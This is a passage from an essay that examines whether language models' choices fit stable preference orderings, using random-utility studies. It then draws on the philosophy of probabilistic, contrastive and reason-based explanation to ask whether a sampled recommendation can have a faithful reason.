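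For the open-weight models, the utility function explained 89 to 98 percent of the variation in the logit gaps. That is impressive for a formula with two free parameters, but Buchanan and Foster had chosen the menus to make the differences in return and risk as informative as possible. On menus drawn at random from the same range of portfolios, the figure fell to 48 to 71 percent, although the estimates of $\beta$ changed little.

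*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika, Xuwang Yin and colleagues, had earlier fitted utilities to a much broader set of choices. It asked language models which of two written outcomes they preferred, then fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers, in which each outcome's utility is normally distributed with its own mean and variance. The choices of larger language models contained fewer cycles and fit the Thurstonian model better.

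### Can a single scale explain the choices?

Fits like these put all the options on one scale and attribute the remaining variation to noise. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, the choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if $x$ beats $y$ at least half the time and $y$ beats $z$ at least half the time, then $x$ beats $z$ at least as often as $x$ beats $y$ and at least as often as $y$ beats $z$. This holds because the gap between $x$ and $z$ on the scale is the sum of the other two gaps, and a larger gap can't make a win less likely.

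Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this condition on seven open-weight models. They asked the models to compare every pair in each of four sets of 50 items. The questions were which joke is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city has more inhabitants, and which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings, with random letters as labels.

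In one case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. To test whether such cases were more common than chance would produce, Chawla and colleagues scored each item by its average win rate, fitted the best nondecreasing curve from score gaps to choice probabilities, and simulated 1,000 datasets from that curve. The real violations were larger on average than the simulated ones in all 28 combinations of model and task, even with the wording and order held fixed.

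The excess varied widely. In the car dilemmas, for a typical wording and order, the choice probabilities fell short of the condition by more than chance would explain. Averaged over triples, this excess ranged from 2.6 percentage points (GPT-OSS 20B) to 9.2 points (OLMo 3 7B). For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was only 0.02 points, which is statistically detectable but hardly matters. The simulation also uses win rates in place of the underlying scores, which is only guaranteed to work well when the scores are close together. The claim that no noise distribution could explain the results is therefore somewhat too strong.

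Chawla and colleagues use "random utility model" to mean only a model with independent noise. Their result counts against such models but is compatible with random utility in the general sense. The professor who always picked the nearest meeting place would fail this test badly.

Choices based on a single utility scale can also violate strong stochastic transitivity if some outcomes are noisier than others. Suppose $x$, $y$ and $z$ have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and only $x$ is noisy, with a standard deviation of 2. Then $x$ beats $y$ 69 percent of the time and $y$ always beats $z$, but $x$ beats $z$ only 84 percent of the time, where strong stochastic transitivity would require 100. In the *Utility Engineering* model, the noise can differ between outcomes, so the test by Chawla and colleagues does not rule that model out, although they count it among the approaches that assume identical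 noise.

### Do several orderings predict better?

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's choices come from several scales instead of one. In their model, each comparison first draws a scale $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. With probability $\alpha_k$ it then tosses a fair coin, and otherwise it follows Luce's rule with that scale's scores $\theta$. The probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

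$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}}+e^{\theta_{jk}}}\right]$$

Luce's rule and a coin toss are both random utility models, and any mixture of random utility models is also a random utility model. Their proposal is therefore a special case of the theory they seem to reject in their terminology.

Each fit could use up to five scales. The effective number of scales it used equals $n$ when $n$ scales have equal weight. In the car dilemmas, this number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and it was 2.57 for human answers to the same dilemmas. Gemma 4's single scale ranks children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The largest group of human comparisons, 59 percent, follows a similar scale, but another 26 percent follow one that ranks doctors and executives above children.

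Adding scales never worsens the fit to the same data, so a better test is how well the model predicts data left out of the fitting. Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the missing probabilities. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single scale. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. The paper plots the gains but gives no overall figure, so it is hard to say how much the extra scales help.

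Other details also suggest caution. In 8 of the 28 combinations, including Gemma 4's answers to the car dilemmas, the fit put essentially all the weight on one scale even though the choices had violated strong stochastic transitivity. Something other than a few competing scales must have caused those violations. On city populations, the fit gave four of the seven models two or more scales, but the extra scales hardly improved the predictions. The fit also pools all the wordings and both orders, so part of what looks like a random draw between scales could be the effect of the prompt.

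Even when the mixture predicts well, its scales may not be preferences. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, two scales with a combined weight of 41 percent rank Denver as the third-largest of the 50 cities, while the main scale ranks it 41st (it is the 19th-largest US city). These scales reflect judgments about size rather than preferences, and the model's answers vary as if its information about Denver changed from run to run. The same could be true of some of the variation in its moral choices.

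### Tests against every mixture of orderings

All of Chawla and colleagues' data come from pairs, which can't reveal violations of regularity. Chang and colleagues built 8,807 menus from 18 Apple Watches, including every pair, every triple and 3 percent of the menus of each larger size. They presented each menu 2,000 times, with the watches in random order, to GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In the prompt, they told the model that it was buying a watch for itself and had to reply with only a number.

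Both models failed the test for random utility. None of the 10,000 simulated resamplings produced deviations as large as the observed ones by chance. The distance to the nearest mixture of orderings, combined across all menus, was 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna and 7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Per menu, the distances are about 0.14 and 0.08, comparable to moving 10 percentage points of probability from one watch to another for GPT-6 Luna and 5 points for DeepSeek. Preferences might therefore still account for most of what these models choose. The test doesn't show which menus caused the failure or whether decoys contributed.

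Some models fail even on pairs. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two short stories described the worse moral violation. The violations concerned seven principles, among them physical harm, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Six sets of stories, each in two presentation orders, gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 altogether. The researchers read the probabilities from the first token of the answer and checked them against three standards:

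| Standard | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ordering that the model follows at least half the time in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ordering that it follows at least 90 percent of the time in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of orderings (general random utility) | 13 of 60 |

The mixture did worse than a single ordering, even though it allows any number of orderings, because choices can have transitive majorities and still fit no mixture, as the second advisor's choices of meeting place did. Confident models are especially likely to fail this way, and the violations can be small. For example, a model that always ranks $x$ below $y$ and $y$ below $z$, but ranks $x$ below $z$ only 90 percent of the time, meets both single-ordering standards and fails the mixture standard. GPT-5.2, the most decisive of the five, met the 90 percent standard in six of its 12 sets and the mixture standard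 in five.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) found much better results in an earlier study, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. They tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on gambles, including those from Tversky's experiment on intransitive preferences, and compared 60,000 one-token answers with both a single preference ordering and a mixture of orderings. Clear violations of transitivity were rare and occurred only in the versions trained for conversation.

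This result is weaker than it looks, because Song and colleagues combined ten answers from each of the two presentation orders. A model that ignored the gambles' contents and always picked the first one would choose each gamble ten times out of 20. It would have passed, because those frequencies fit both a single ordering with ties and a mixture of orderings.

When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's 12 sets by averaging them, four of the five models satisfied the mixture standard, including Google's Gemini, which hadn't satisfied it in any individual set. The averaged orderings looked sensible and similar across the four models, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. But for three of the four, the averaged ordering didn't match the ordering from any individual set.

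Averaging can hide a failure of random utility but can't create one, because an average of several mixtures of preference rankings is itself a mixture of preference rankings. This makes the failure on the watches more convincing. If GPT-6 Luna's choices had fitted some mixture for every list order, they would also have fitted one after Chang and colleagues randomized the order. Averaging can, however, create violations of strong stochastic transitivity, so Chawla and colleagues were right to repeat their test within each wording and order.

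### Is the option the thing or the prompt?

A critic could say that these tests misidentify the options. If a model's choice depends on order and wording, it may be ranking pieces of text in a certain layout. "The train, listed first" would then be a different option from "the train, listed second". A model could have a stable ranking of such options and still look inconsistent to someone who thinks it is choosing between journeys.

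There is plenty of evidence that the order of the options affects what models choose. In the moral choices, reversing each pair changed the resulting ranking, or whether there was a ranking at all, in 26 of 30 comparisons. For one set of stories, xAI's Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven violations with the pairs in one order and as the second-least bad with them reversed.

Wording also matters, though its effect is less consistent across models. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their sentences with a compact list of returns and standard deviations, Ministral's $\beta$ fell from 0.011 to 0.004. In the earlier example, this raises its probability of taking the riskier portfolio from 44 to 54 percent, making that portfolio the more likely choice. Llama 3.1 8B went from being one of the more risk-averse models to being almost indifferent to risk. Gemma 4 31B's $\beta$ stayed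 between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under all three wordings they tried.

The usual reply is that these effects matter only when the model has little preference either way. People who are nearly indifferent also choose for trivial reasons. Buchanan and Foster counted how often each open-weight model picked the same position in both layouts, which means that position decided the choice. This happened in none of 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better in both return and risk, in 14 percent of those where higher returns came with higher risk, and in 42 percent of those designed to make the two portfolios equally attractive.

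This reply only partly succeeds. Buchanan and Foster say that position has no economic consequence because it decides only between identical portfolios, but the 14 percent concerns portfolios with different returns and risks. Users also most need to know the model's preferences when they face these trade-offs, since the choice is obvious when one portfolio offers a higher return at lower risk. And a reason usually describes the chosen option rather than its place in the list. If the travel model would have recommended whichever option came first, "because it is cheaper" leaves out the deciding factor, even if the model does have a weak preference for low fares.

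If we accepted the critic's redescription and treated each layout as a separate option, the preferences would be real but very narrow, and they would no longer support the general reasons that people want. For example, "I prefer cheaper travel" implies that the model would still prefer the cheaper journey if the same journeys were listed in a different order.

### Answers without reasoning

Most of these experiments also force the model to answer immediately. Buchanan and Foster say they measure a model's default preference before it reasons. Users often see answers that follow a chain of thought, and the preferences in those answers might be different or more stable.

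There is little evidence so far that reasoning makes choices more stable. Buchanan and Foster let four of the open-weight models explain their reasoning before choosing. Choices became more predictable, with $\kappa$ rising in all four models, but risk aversion fell in two and rose in the other two. The effect of position also grew, even relative to $\kappa$. Without reasoning, being listed first affected Llama 3.1 8B's choices about as much as 4.5 extra percentage points of return. With reasoning, the effect was equivalent to about 14 points. Reasoning may lead a model to settle early on whichever option it discusses first, though the experiment does not establish this.

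Chawla and colleagues included several models that reason before they answer, such as DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, and recorded only their final choices. These models also violated strong stochastic transitivity, although GPT-OSS had the smallest excess of the seven models in the car dilemmas.

These are mostly small models, and stronger ones may make steadier choices when they reason first. The larger commercial models in the other tests all answered without a chain of thought. For now, a test on one-token answers is good evidence about a model that answers that way, but weaker evidence about the same model when it writes out its reasons first. Explaining a reasoned recommendation would require sampling complete answers, including the reasoning, and applying the tests to the final choices.

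### Is there a utility inside the model?

Buchanan and Foster justify reading logits as utilities by noting that softmax sampling is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to the logits and choosing the largest. But this equivalence holds for any logits within a single prompt, including those of a model that has learned only to predict which letter usually comes next, so it can't be evidence that the model has preferences. That evidence has to come from how the logits change between prompts, where the results are mixed. The utilities change sensibly with return and risk, but they also change with position and irrelevant portfolios.

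Even a close fit across prompts might reflect only how often people recommend moderate risk in financial writing, rather than a preference. The results on cities support this caution, because the same kind of scale also fits factual guesses. Chawla and colleagues say they use "preferences" only to describe behaviour and make no claim about the mechanism.

Economists have never needed to find a utility function inside a person's head, because a compact summary that predicts new choices is useful whatever produces those choices. The same reasoning seems right for language models when we only want to describe the policy's pattern of choices. But when we cite a preference to explain why the model gave a particular answer, we are also claiming that the preference helped to produce that answer.

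The other reply is to look at the models' internal activations. *Utility Engineering* trained simple linear predictors, known as probes, on these activations. The probes could predict the fitted utilities of outcomes, and did so more accurately in larger models. The activations therefore contain this information in an accessible form, but the model may not use it to choose, because activations also carry much information that has no effect on the output. To show that the model does use it, someone would have to change the activations along the direction that the probe found and check whether the choices change as the utilities predict.

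### Which preferences can a reason cite?

A model's reason can safely refer to one stable preference ordering when the options differ greatly in value. Every open-weight model chose the portfolio with the higher return and lower risk, regardless of where it appeared among the options. "Because it pays more and is less risky" fits all of those choices, although it tells the user little. Some harder choices also mostly follow one ordering, such as Gemma 4 31B's answers to the car dilemmas. Explaining those answers by the protection of children would describe the general pattern well, if not every choice.

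In other cases, several orderings describe the choices better than one. A reason can then cite a preference only as the one at work in that run. "This time I gave more weight to age than to status" could be true, but "I always put children first" would be false of any run whose ordering did not put them first. The fit doesn't show which ordering a given run used, and as Fishburn's example showed, choice frequencies alone may not determine what the orderings are.

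No fixed mixture of preference orderings can explain the choices between watches. If GPT-6 Luna says that it chose a watch because it prefers the larger size, that preference may well have contributed. But as with the two pens, a complete explanation might also have to mention the other options. If swapping two options reverses the answer, the actual reason may be that the model found them about equally good and chose the one in the favoured position.

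The traveller can check for some of this by asking the same question several times with the plane listed first, with different wording, and with an expensive, slow coach added. If the model still recommends the train about 70 percent of the time, the explanation can reasonably cite a settled preference. If that share changes sharply when the plane is listed first, "because it is cheaper" leaves out the effect of list order, which she would want to know about.

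## Can there be a reason for an outcome that chance decided?

Even if the travel model's preferences were steady, a random draw would still decide which recommendation the traveller received. Philosophers of science have long asked whether we can explain an event that might not have happened under exactly the same prior conditions. Philosophers of action have asked what makes something the reason a person acted on, and whether it can still be her reason if chance played a part in her decision. The traveller takes "because it is cheaper" as both an explanation and a reason, so both debates are relevant.

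### Do likely outcomes have better explanations?

Carl Hempel, in his 1965 essay *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, held that an explanation must show that the event was to be expected. We can deduce the event from the circumstances and the laws if the laws are deterministic, but laws that give only probabilities must make the event highly probable. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, illustrates this by supposing that infectious mononucleosis causes swollen lymph glands in 99 percent of cases. On Hempel's account, the disease explains why a patient has swollen glands, but nothing explains why one of the few patients without swelling does not.

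Railton reads Hempel as requiring an explanation to make the outcome practically certain. On that reading, neither of the travel model's answers has an explanation. Sober puts Hempel's threshold at a probability of one half in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*. On that reading, the train answer, at 0.7, has an explanation and the plane answer, at 0.3, has none, although the same process produces both from the same prompt.

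Railton finds this arbitrary. Suppose a truly random wheel of fortune has 99 red stops and one black one. On Hempel's account, we can explain why the wheel stopped on red, but not why it stopped on black. Nor can we explain why it halted at any particular red stop, since each has a probability of only 1 in 100, yet the wheel can't land on red without halting at one of them. The same is true of a language model's answers. The model may be likely to recommend the train, but it could have worded the recommendation in thousands of ways, and the exact text the traveller received was very improbable.

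Richard Jeffrey replied to Hempel in 1969 that we explain the outcome of a chance process by understanding the process, and that "the explanation is the same no matter what the outcome". Wesley Salmon took a similar view. In Sober's example, two parents each carry one copy of gene variant A and one of B, so their child has a 1/4 chance of inheriting two copies of A. If the child does inherit two copies, the way parents pass on their genes explains that outcome, even though it was unlikely.

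Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, started from the opposite idea, that a good explanation raises the event's probability or makes it high, and that the more it does so, the better it is. He thought this idea needed refining, and the two conditions do differ. A factor that raised the plane's probability from 0.05 to 0.3 would make it six times as high but still low.

Jeffrey seems right about the process as a whole, which explains the train and the plane equally well. But the traveller's sentence cites only the fare, which raised the train's probability from 0.4 to 0.7 and lowered the plane's from 0.6 to 0.3.

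### Explaining an event by its chance

Railton turned Jeffrey's idea into a full account. His main example is a uranium-238 nucleus, which lasts 6.5 billion years on average before it emits an alpha particle, so its chance of decaying in any given year is about 1 in 6.5 billion. To explain a decay, we start with the theory of how alpha particles escape from a nucleus and derive the chance of decay for every nucleus of this type. We then note that this nucleus was of that type and so had that chance. Finally we add, in parentheses, that it did decay. Railton grants that this doesn't show why the decay had to happen, or why anyone should have expected it, because neither was the case. He thinks anyone who wants more than this account is asking for "chances without chance", and that the account does explain why the decay improbably took place.

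For the travel model, the theory describes how the network computes its scores and how softmax turns them into probabilities. We derive from it that this prompt gives the train a probability of 0.7, then add that the train was sampled. The explanation of a plane recommendation would differ only in the probability and in the final statement of which option was sampled. The fare belongs in both explanations because it is part of why the train's probability was as high as 0.7 and the plane's as low as 0.3. Railton's account does explain the single output, but everything in the explanation except the final statement concerns the probabilities.

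Under this account, an explanation must also include a mechanism. A falling barometer predicts bad weather without causing it. Falling air pressure helps cause it, but Railton says we still explain the weather poorly if we don't know how the pressure changes it. Someone who knew only that the fare line raises the train's probability would be in a similar position, because she couldn't tell whether the price or just the extra mention of a train raises it.

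Explanations of this type can also form a chain. Once we add that the nucleus decayed, the decay can explain a mark on a nearby photographic plate. Similarly, if the travel model's written reasoning influences its answer, an opening about price can help explain the recommendation, although we can explain the opening itself only by citing the chance that the model would produce it.

The account requires real chances. Railton writes that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance". He accepts that this probably excludes roulette wheels and weather forecasts, where the probabilities reflect our ignorance of the starting conditions. Most software draws its random numbers from a deterministic procedure that starts from a seed. Given the seed, the travel model was always going to recommend the train, so on a strict reading the 0.7 is not a chance and cannot explain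 the recommendation.

This seems too strict for our purposes. An operator could replace the procedure with a device that measures quantum noise, and the traveller would notice no difference. It would be odd if the quality of the model's explanations depended on that replacement. Sober allows a less strict view, on which probabilities between zero and one can be objective even in a deterministic world.

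### Why the train rather than the plane?

Lewis (1986), in *Causal Explanation*, argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. For chance events, he counts something as a cause if the event would have been much less probable without it. If a drop from 0.7 to 0.4 counts as "much less probable", the fare was a cause of the recommendation in every run that ended in "train". Lewis also thinks that explanations can be more or less complete, and that nobody will ever have all of one. "Because it is cheaper" could therefore be a correct explanation, even though it is a small part of the full one.

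But people often want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne rather than the others, because it would equally have been a cause of a visit to any of them. The answer has to be something in the history of what happened that would have been missing from the history of the alternative.

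For a chance event, no such difference exists. Everything that led up to the uranium's decay could also have led up to its survival. Lewis concludes that we can explain why a chance event happened, but never why it happened rather than its alternative, whatever the probabilities were. If the travel model's last draw is truly random, this applies to the train, which had a probability of 0.7, and would still apply if the probability were 0.99.

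Some runs of a language model do contain the difference that Lewis asks for. If the software outputs "train" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.7, a draw of 0.2 is part of the history of "train" and could not have been part of the history of "plane". The draw answers the contrastive question, but it is no use to the traveller as a reason. A chain of thought may supply a better answer. If only runs that begin by discussing speed end in "plane", this run's discussion of price helps to explain why it ended in "train" instead.

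Lewis's position is least convincing when the odds are very uneven. If a coin with a heavy bias towards heads lands heads, the bias seems a perfectly good explanation of why it didn't land tails. Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls it an untenable compromise to allow explanations of chance events but no contrastive ones. As Sober sets out his condition, a factor $X$ is relevant to why $E$ happened rather than $A$ when

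$$P(E \mid X \text{ and } (E \text{ or } A)) \neq P(E \mid E \text{ or } A)$$

with the background held fixed. We take for granted that one of the two happened, and ask whether learning $X$ changes the probability that it was $E$. Suppose that half of all the travel prompts include the fare line. The train's overall probability is then 0.55, and learning that the line was present raises it to 0.7, so the fare is relevant.

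The condition can distinguish one contrast from another even when the outcome is not determined. Suppose the model recommends the train, plane and coach with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and adding a line about the coach's slow journey changes these to 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. Although the line makes the train more likely, the train's share of the runs that end in train or plane stays at four sevenths, so the line is irrelevant to why the model recommended the train rather than the plane. The train's share of the runs that end in train or coach rises from four sevenths to three quarters, so the coach's slowness helps to explain why the model recommended the train rather than the coach.

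Sober objects that the condition is symmetrical. In the two-option example, the fare line raises the train's probability from 0.55 to 0.7 and lowers the plane's from 0.45 to 0.3. Hitchcock's condition therefore makes the line just as relevant when the model recommends the plane rather than the train. But nobody would say that the model recommended the plane rather than the train because the train was cheap. Sober holds that $X$ explains why $E$ happened rather than $A$ only if $X$ helped to cause $E$, helped to prevent $A$, and made $E$ more probable than $A$.

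Sober applies this to an urn with 20 percent green balls and 80 percent red. If 1,000 random draws produce 795 red balls and 205 green ones, the urn's contents explain why each red ball was red rather than green, but not why each green ball was green rather than red. They do explain why each green ball was green rather than purple, since the urn contains no purple balls.

Here are the questions that the fare line and the model's probabilities can answer on each account. (Sober reports that Hitchcock found evidence of Lewis's restriction in Railton and Salmon too.)

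| Account | Why the train (0.7)? | Why the plane (0.3)? | Why the train rather than the plane? | Why the plane rather than the train? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel, with a threshold of one half | Yes | No | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Lewis, Railton and Salmon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hitchcock | Yes | Yes | Yes | The fare is relevant, but counted against the plane |
| Sober | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

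Sober's requirement that $E$ be more probable than $A$ can rule out explanations that cite a large effect. If the fare line had raised the train's probability from 0.1 to 0.45, its effect would have been larger than in the original example, but the plane would still have been more likely. Under Sober's requirement, we then couldn't cite the fare to explain why the model recommended the train rather than the plane.

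Hitchcock and Sober both allow contrastive reasons by comparing probabilities, which are the same in every run with the same prompt. If the fare explains why one run ended in "train" rather than "plane", it explains every other run of that prompt that ended in "train" in the same way. Their accounts therefore support a reason that is true of the distribution and applies to any sample with that outcome. Lewis requires a reason particular to the run, and if the draw is truly random, there may not be one.

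### When the reason counted against the outcome

If the model recommends the plane although the prompt mentions a cheap train fare, it doesn't necessarily do so despite the fare. An example from *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock, 2003) shows why. Birth control pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is itself a significant risk factor for clots, so for some women the pills lower the overall risk. Suppose that Betty is one of these women, takes the pills and develops a clot. Did she develop it because of the pills or despite them?

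Hitchcock answers that the pills have two component effects: they promote clots directly, and they prevent clots by preventing pregnancy. Their net effect is preventive. He thinks there is no further fact about whether the pills "really" caused the clot, and that which effect is useful to cite depends on the purpose. A woman deciding whether to take the pills should consider the net effect, while a company trying to make a safer pill should study the direct effect.

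The travel model could work the same way. Suppose the fare line describes the cheap ticket as non-refundable. In a tenth of all runs, the model then discusses the risk that plans will change and recommends the plane. It never reasons this way without the line. In another two tenths, it recommends the plane because of its speed. The line still cuts the plane's overall probability from 0.6 to 0.3. But in a third of the runs that end in "plane", the line led to the recommendation by prompting the discussion of changed plans.

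A test that compared only the overall probabilities would miss this and count the fare as a reason against the plane in every run. Lewis's account can handle the case because it also counts something as a cause if it leads to the event through a series of steps, each dependent on the one before. This is the best case for a reason that belongs to a single sample, but it depends on an intermediate step that differs between runs. If all the randomness came from the final draw, nothing would distinguish a plane recommendation that the fare line had helped cause from any other.

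### Having a reason and acting on it

So far, a reason has been anything that explains the outcome. Donald Davidson's 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* asked what makes something a person's motivating reason, the one she acted on. Suppose a woman takes the train, and she both wants to save money and is afraid of flying. Both are reasons for her to take the train, but she might have taken it only out of fear. Saving money would then be a reason she had but not the one she acted on. Davidson argued that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her action.

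Causing an action isn't enough to make something the reason for it, as he later pointed out. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight, and realises he could be if he loosened his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that he lets go. His desire caused the movement, but he didn't let go for that reason. Similarly, the fare line could make the model more likely to write "train" just by repeating the word, without being a reason for the recommendation.

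Davidson's condition is hard to apply when the agent has reasons on both sides and chance decides. Suppose the woman is no longer afraid of flying. She wants to save money, which favours the train, and to arrive early, which favours the plane. If her decision is undetermined and she takes the train, we would naturally say she did it to save money. But she would have had the same two desires beforehand if she had flown, so it is hard to say what made the desire to save money the one she acted on.

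Neil Levy argues that an undetermined choice must be luck if the agent lacked a decisive reason for it. McCall and Lowe reply that he assumes a decisive reason has to make the choice inevitable. In their view, the decisive reason is the one the agent acted on, and it can explain why she did one thing rather than another without making her choice inevitable. This shows that reasons don't have to exclude chance. But McCall and Lowe take for granted that she acted on one of her reasons rather than the others, and Davidson asked what makes that true.

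The desire to save money made the train more likely, while the desire to arrive early made it less likely. If raising the probability of a choice is enough to count as causing it, then the desire to save money satisfies Davidson's condition whenever she takes the train, and the desire to arrive early satisfies it whenever she flies.

This standard works less well when two reasons favor the same choice. If the woman wants to save money and is afraid of flying, each reason makes her more likely to take the train, so by this standard she acts on both every time she takes it. We could no longer say that she went out of fear alone this time, which was the distinction Davidson wanted to explain. Similarly, low emissions and a cheap fare might both raise the travel model's probability of recommending the train. Unless something else differs between the runs, "because it is cheaper" and "because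 it is greener" are then equally true of every run that recommends the train.

### Replaying the decision

Peter van Inwagen argued in 2000 that an undetermined decision is not really up to the person who makes it. His rollback argument is directed against the view that people have free will only because their choices are undetermined. Buchak's *Free Acts and Chance* presents it with the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to lie when nothing determines what she will do. Suppose that she lies, and God then returns the universe to the moment before her decision and lets events run again, thousands of times. She might lie in 35 of the first 100 replays, 326 of the first 1,000 and 3,076 of the first 10,000. We would become confident that the proportion was settling at about 0.3, which means she also had a 30 percent chance of lying on the original occasion. On this argument, whether she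 lied was a matter of chance, like the toss of a biased coin, so she did not act freely.

Buchak rejects van Inwagen's claim that the proportion of lies must settle. His argument relies on the law of large numbers, which applies only if Alice has the same definite probability of lying in every replay, and this is what he was trying to establish. She might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. The proportion of lies would then swing between about 1/11 and 10/11 forever. If free acts have no objective probability before they happen, nothing in the story makes such a pattern unlikely.

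This reply isn't available for a stochastic policy, because the network computes the probability, and anyone who can rerun the model with the same prompt and settings can closely imitate the replays. Barring small numerical differences between runs, the proportion of train recommendations will almost certainly approach 0.7. Whether the model could still have a reason for one of them depends on the last step of the argument, which infers from an outcome's having a definite chance that it is a mere matter of chance.

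That step is about freedom, and a person can act for a reason without acting freely. A determinist who thinks nobody is free can still say that Alice lied to protect a friend. So even if van Inwagen is right, her lie could still have had a reason. But in 7 out of 10 of the replays Alice tells the truth after exactly the same deliberation, and nothing about her beforehand distinguishes those replays from the ones in which she lies.

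Robert Kane argues that an agent may have a reason whichever way an undetermined choice turns out. In his best-known example, from *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She wants to stop and help, but she also wants to get to the meeting for the sake of her career. Kane supposes that she is trying to make both choices at once and that each effort hinders the other, so the outcome is undetermined. Whichever choice she makes, she succeeds in something she was trying to do, and does it for reasons she had and now endorses. If she stops in 70 of 100 replays, she helps for moral reasons in those 70 and hurries on for her career in the other 30.

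Of these views, Kane's most strongly supports the claim that there is a reason for the single outcome. The reason differs between the replays, and each is the woman's own. It doesn't explain why she acted on her conscience this time rather than her ambition, and Kane accepts that her earlier reasons don't fully settle that. Much of the dispute about luck in free will is about whether this matters. Elzein discusses versions of the luck objection that rest on a demand for contrastive explanations, and notes that some philosophers deny that such explanations are relevant to a person's control over her choice.

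It is harder for Kane to say what distinguishes the woman's choice from a coin toss. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, argues that people who locate free will in undetermined actions can't plausibly distinguish those actions from openly randomized outcomes that nobody would count as free. Suppose the businesswoman decides to stop if a biased coin lands heads and to walk on if it lands tails. The replays would still split 70 to 30. But if she stopped, "I stopped because he needed help" would leave out the coin, which decided the outcome. Kane can answer that in his version she was trying to help and succeeded, whereas here she was only trying to obey the coin.

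That answer depends on what happens inside the agent, and is difficult to extend to the travel model. The fare raises the train's score and the flight time raises the plane's score, which looks a little like two competing efforts. But when the model answers immediately, the competition ends in a pair of probabilities, and the decoder picks an answer at random according to them. The model may then endorse the sampled answer, but this is weak evidence that it has a reason in Kane's sense, because the answer is by then part of its input. A model that works through the case for each option in a chain of thought before answering is a better candidate, at least if the reasoning influences the answer.

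### Picking and choosing

Sometimes people act sensibly without any reason for the particular option they take. A shopper who wants soup and takes one of several identical cans has a reason to take a can, but no reason to take that one over the others. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this "picking" in their 1977 paper *Picking and Choosing*. They reserved "choosing" for cases where a person's selection among options is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them" (quoted in Sunstein, *Picking vs. Choosing*).

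People also pick when the outcome matters. Someone who has to open one of two doors with no idea what is behind either can only pick, even if her life depends on it. A tired traveller may pick a hotel from a list because comparing them all isn't worth the effort. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses hard cases, where each option has reasons in its favour but those reasons don't settle which one to take. Kane's businesswoman may be in this position, although he would say that she chooses.

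Picking also differs from tossing a coin. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, separates it from formal lotteries, hunches and brute desires, and argues that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. The shopper only has to show that any of the cans would do to justify picking one, but to justify choosing it, she has to show what was better about it.

A policy's probabilities alone don't show whether it is picking. A shopper who tends to reach to the right may take the right-hand can seven times out of ten without preferring it. The professor who always chose the nearest meeting place had a preference every time, even though each place was sometimes the nearest. A better test is whether the differences between the options affect the outcome. The travel model's recommendation would look like picking if its probabilities had been 0.5 and 0.5 whatever the fares, journey times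 and other features of the options.

In the travel example they do, provided the fare line matters because of the price. But they don't determine the outcome, so by the strict definition the model isn't choosing between the train and the plane either. It is perhaps most like someone who loads a die according to her preferences and then follows the result. She has a reason for how she loaded the die and for leaving some options off it, so she can explain why she didn't walk. The low fare is a reason why "train" was a likely result, but if the die came up "plane", she would have to cite the same fare as something she had weighed and given only limited influence.

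A person who has picked can truthfully say, when asked why, that either option would have done and she happened to take this one. That answer sounds less helpful than "because it is cheaper", but it would tell the traveller that the plane would have been a reasonable recommendation too, which she might well want to know.

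## What would the model have answered on this occasion if the reason had been absent?

Even if either recommendation would have been reasonable, the traveller may want to know whether the low fare, the one reason she was given, made the difference this time. She is asking about sample-level faithfulness, which in its simplest form requires that the same run would have ended in a different recommendation without the fare line.

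She can't find out by rerunning the model without the line, because the second run uses new random numbers as well as a new prompt. More runs only give better estimates of the two probabilities, 0.7 with the line and 0.4 without it. A clinical trial has the same limitation. If 70 percent of treated patients recover and 40 percent of untreated patients do, the treatment works, but a treated patient who recovered can't learn from the trial whether she would have recovered without the treatment.

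In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) describe the gap using Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. The lowest level covers which things occur together, the middle level covers what happens after someone changes something, and the highest covers what would have happened in a case we have already observed if something had been different. Two causal models can match completely on the lower two levels and still differ on the highest.

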